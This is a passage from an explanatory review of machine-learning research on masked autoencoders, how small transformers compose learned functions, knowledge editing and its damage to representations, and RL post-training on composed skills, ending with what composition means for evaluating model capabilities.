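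*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) studies masked autoencoders, which learn without labels by filling in hidden square patches of an image. It proves that the training objective for a linear version is ordinary reconstruction plus a penalty for relying on pixels within the same patch. Larger patches or a higher masking ratio (the share of patches hidden) therefore make the model use more distant parts of the image. In deep networks, larger patches had the same effect, but the masking ratio had much less effect. The paper suggests that masking works because it selects features that recur across patches, which many perception tasks can use. Broader features are not always better, however. On CIFAR-10, small patches with a high masking ratio gave the best accuracy, although they made training slower.

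### Does redundancy explain shared representations?

Ramesh believes that redundancy is the main reason one representation can serve many tasks. If many parts of an input predict the answer, a network does not have to find one particular set of features, and features learned for one task will often work for another. He also suspects a selection effect, in which people and other organisms take on redundant tasks because these are the only ones they can readily solve with limited resources. Deciding whether two random bits differ is an example of a task without redundancy, since neither bit alone gives any information about the answer.

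The experiments provide stronger evidence that perception tasks are redundant than they do for this explanation. Each network learned one task from one band. The results show that the same band can be enough for recognizing objects and for estimating depth, but the two networks may have used quite different features of it.

Another, simpler explanation is that networks can perform all the image tasks well using low frequencies, and training favours the directions that vary most, which are mostly low frequencies. A representation of these coarse features could serve many tasks even if fine detail were useless. Redundancy would then explain only why networks lose so little by neglecting the detail. To separate the two explanations, researchers could construct tasks that depend equally on coarse features but differ in redundancy, and measure how well representations transfer between them.

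Both explanations allow for competition between tasks trained together, which does occur among image tasks on CIFAR-100. The separating training paths are consistent with this, because tasks that share much of their early training may still need different representations later. The 2025 theory of linear models does not settle the matter, because it describes many models learning one task and does not cover whether what they learn is useful for another.

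## How small transformers combine what they have learned

The vision studies leave open whether one network can use two abilities in sequence, such as translating a passage and then summarizing it. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh and colleagues studied this by training small transformers to chain artificial functions. Lubana and Ramesh conceived the project, and Ramesh led the experiments. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

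### Chains of functions

Each input starts with tokens that name functions, usually five, followed by six data tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The model has to apply the functions to the data one after another. Most of the functions are bijections, which use a lookup table to give each of the ten symbols a unique replacement and apply the same table to all six tokens. The others are permutations, which rearrange the six tokens.

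In a simple example, F₁ adds 3 to each digit in a string and drops any tens, and F₂ subtracts each digit from 9. Starting from 277049, F₁ gives 500372, and F₂ turns that into 499627. Applying F₂ first and then F₁ gives 055283. The experiments use random lookup tables instead of rules like these. The researchers wrote their training examples in two formats.

| Format | Training example |
|---|---|
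| Step-by-step | F₁ F₂ 277049 500372 499627 |
| Direct | F₁ F₂ 277049 499627 |

In the direct format, the two functions merge into one that subtracts each digit from 6 and adds 10 if the result is negative. The example doesn't show which part of the change came from F₁.

In the main experiment, each of the five positions has four bijections of its own. The identity function, which changes nothing and can go in any position, brings the total to 21 functions. A composition is in-order if every function stays in its own position, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions. Allowing any function in any position gives 21⁵ = 4,084,101 compositions, nearly all of them out-of-order. About 3.4 million of these are distinct chains, since moving the identity has no effect. Tying functions to positions imitates a bias in ordinary text, where multiplication, for example, seldom involves long numbers.

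### In-order and out-of-order results

The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples. For each composition they tested, they ran the model on 1,000 inputs and measured the share of the six final tokens it got right.

| Format | Functions in the chain | Compositions in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | 21, each with at most one function besides the identity | Fails on longer chains |
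| Step-by-step | Five bijections | The same 21 and 10 longer ones | Nearly all 3,125 |
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | 30 to 100 at random | Nearly all 3,125 |
| Direct | Five bijections | 2,000 at random | Fails on new chains |
| Direct | Two bijections | 500 of 625 | Fails on new chains |
| Direct | A bijection and a permutation | 250 of 625 | All 625 |

A hundred compositions are only 3 percent of the 3,125, so memorization cannot explain the success of the step-by-step format. But to handle most in-order compositions, the model had to train on chains of at least three functions. Training only on single functions or only on chains of two was not enough.

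The type of network mattered too. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time, reached up to 100 percent accuracy on the compositions they had trained on, but never exceeded 28.8 percent on new ones. Guessing would give about 10 percent. A single-layer transformer could generalize to new compositions in the step-by-step format.

Models trained only on in-order compositions failed when functions moved to unfamiliar positions. Adding 100 out-of-order compositions to the training data helped, but accuracy still fell as chains grew longer and more functions were out of place. The abstract's claim that transformers generalize to "combinatorially many functions" is therefore somewhat overstated. Its clearest support comes from a version with the same four bijections in every position, where only 1,365 of the 3,125 compositions are distinct chains.

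### Why the direct format is harder

A transformer runs through all its layers once for every token it writes. In the step-by-step format, it can write the result of F₁, read it back and use the same layers again for F₂. In the direct format, it has to compute the whole chain in one pass, so the layer that computes F₁ must come before the layer that computes F₂. If the functions can also occur in the opposite order, the model needs a second copy of one of them in another layer.

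Ramesh and colleagues estimated how many training compositions each format needs. If there are F functions and chains of length L, and a model learns a function as soon as it occurs in training, the step-by-step format needs on the order of (F log F)/L random compositions to cover every function. The direct format should need about L times as many, on the order of F log F, because every function has to occur in each of the L positions.

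This cannot be the whole explanation. In the main experiment each function has a fixed position, so one copy of each would be enough. The 2,000 compositions are also far more than the estimate requires. The researchers proved that a transformer with one layer per function can solve a simplified version of the direct problem. They suspect that training does not find this solution because memorizing the training compositions is easier than working out the separate functions from their combined effects.

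Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with stricter tests in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained models on 80 percent of the compositions of six bijections and tested them on the remaining 20 percent, counting an answer as correct only if every token was correct. Without the identity function, direct models scored zero at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

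Ramesh and colleagues had found limited but nonzero accuracy in the direct format. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the average included compositions from the training data, and because adding the identity function creates different chains with the same effect. The first reason is convincing, since 2,000 of the 3,125 compositions were in the training data. The second does not seem to fit the main experiment, where each position has its own functions and two in-order chains would have the same effect only by coincidence.

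The same team also used functions such as sorting letters or picking out vowels, where different chains often give the same result. Direct models scored 4 percent when no test chain had an equivalent in the training data and 70 percent when all of them did. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail whenever a chain produces a new overall function. Pairing a bijection with a permutation appears to be an exception, because all 625 pairs are different functions. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that direct models succeed here because the bijection changes the symbols and the permutation changes their positions. Such a pair also gives the same result in either order, which is not generally true of two bijections.

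### Attention selects and feed-forward layers compute

Ramesh and colleagues also investigated how the step-by-step models work. They first proved that a one-layer transformer can solve a simplified version of the problem. In their construction, the attention layer copies the name of the next function to the position of the current data token. The feed-forward layer then looks up the answer for that function and symbol. With 21 functions and 10 symbols, the feed-forward layer needs at least 210 internal units, one for each pair, while the trained models needed about 500.

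A trained one-layer model behaved much like the construction. At each step, it attended almost entirely to the name of the current function and the data token to be changed. For the 12-layer model, the researchers measured prediction accuracy after each earlier layer by applying the final output layer there. Accuracy jumped after feed-forward layers near the end and rarely rose after attention layers. This is consistent with attention selecting the function and the feed-forward layers computing it. However, both results come from observing intact models, and disabling a layer would be a stronger test of what it does.

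### Finding paths

In these experiments the input names every step. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, studied a problem in which the model has to find the steps itself. They built a network of points joined by one-way links and trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. Writing out the path before answering gave better accuracy than answering directly, especially when the training paths were shorter than those in the test, because the model could join pieces of paths it had learned. It also tended to choose short paths. The behavior of a one-layer version suggests a reason for this. Its choices nearly matched a rule that adds the vectors for the current point and the goal, then moves to the point whose vector fits the sum best. On 500 new pairs of points, this rule was 99.8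 percent accurate and the model 99.6 percent. In another experiment, example paths in the prompt showed how to cross between regions of the network. The model could follow regions in new orders, but not in chains longer than those in its training data. Khona and colleagues expect language models to have the same limit, but they did not test any.

### Editing facts

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studies knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Ramesh contributed to the design and helped write the paper. The team arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders and trained a transformer on facts such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. The model recalled 94 to 99 percent of the facts, and its representations of the entities also formed rings. The team then edited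 single facts with ROME, a widely used method. Correcting a wrong answer lowered recall of the other facts by about 22 percentage points. Inserting a false answer one place from the true one lowered it by less than 2 points, but inserting one two places away lowered it by about 67. With MEMIT, a newer method, corrections lowered recall by 7 to 10 points, and the loss from false answers again jumped between one place and two. Across the edited models, the loss of accuracy correlated closely with the distortion of the rings (r² = 0.905).

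Nishi and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect in language models. In Llama 3 8B, the representations of the twelve months form a ring. They inserted false facts about the order of the months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The further the false answers were from the true ones, from one month to three, the more distorted the ring became and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. They also edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 cities in the wrong country. Choosing the country furthest from the true one in the model's representations caused only about 15 percent more distortion than choosing the nearest. They regard distortion as a likely cause of the damage but do not claim to have proved it.

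### Evidence from larger models

The finding that separate functions are not enough has the closest parallel in larger models. In most of the related studies, researchers took a language model already trained on text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. *OMEGA* (2025) did this with separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on the individual skills, but they did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials.

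*Select and Improve* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts if the model had first trained on some two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could already solve the individual problems. This failure closely resembles that of training on single functions.

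Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models can gain new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension with its own result. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports Yuan and colleagues with a transformer that first learned chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. The initial training on chains may have given the model some practice in composition, which could explain part of the disagreement.

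Researchers agree more that training on composed examples helps. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably help with composed tasks.

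Some structures are still hard. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to build kinds of expression it had not trained on, but remained unreliable on those with most of their operations on the right-hand side. This is similar to the partial success on out-of-order chains. None of these studies shows how many composed examples a large model needs, because ordinary text already contains many.

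The warning about editing has held up well. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that methods which change weights consistently damaged core abilities. Simply storing the new facts outside the model and retrieving them when needed worked better in every condition they tested. They also trace the damage to the geometry of representations, but to a different part of it. If an edit shifts a representation by c along some direction, they measure the relative change as

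R = √n · |c| / σ,

where n is the number of sample inputs and σ/√n is the typical size of the representation along that direction. The same shift is therefore a thousand times larger in relative terms where σ is a thousand times smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest and smallest values of σ within a layer differ by a factor of more than a million.

This explanation does not require facts to lie on rings, so it could apply more widely than that of Nishi and colleagues. It also does not assume that the fragile directions carry important information. Besides retrieval, another remedy under study is to protect the directions that hold core knowledge. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) takes this approach and reports that it substantially improves MEMIT and another editing method over long series of edits.

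### Listing what a model can do

Ramesh and his four coauthors conclude that composition makes it hard to list a model's capabilities. If an evaluator tested the 21 functions one at a time, a model trained only on single functions would pass, and so would a model that also trained on ten longer compositions. Yet only the second could carry out nearly all 3,125 in-order compositions. Ramesh does not appear to have made a public statement of his own on AI risk or governance.

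Evaluators therefore need to test combinations as well as single abilities. They can rarely test every combination, and the average from a random sample may hide whether a particular one works or fails. Results also depend on the format, since a model may fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out the steps.

A combination that is absent from the training data may still do the same thing as one that is present, so choosing absent combinations is not enough either. For simple sequence tasks, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) gives a way to compute from the training data which new inputs a model could handle just by swapping fragments that have the same effect. Pruthi and colleagues propose that a test composition should count as new only if its overall function is new. They trained Llama3-8B to predict the output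 of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs for the same functions, but only slightly when it did not. Equivalence may not be the only reason for this difference, because real programs vary in many ways that the researchers could not control. Even so, a benchmark that splits such programs at random could greatly overstate how well a model handles new ones.
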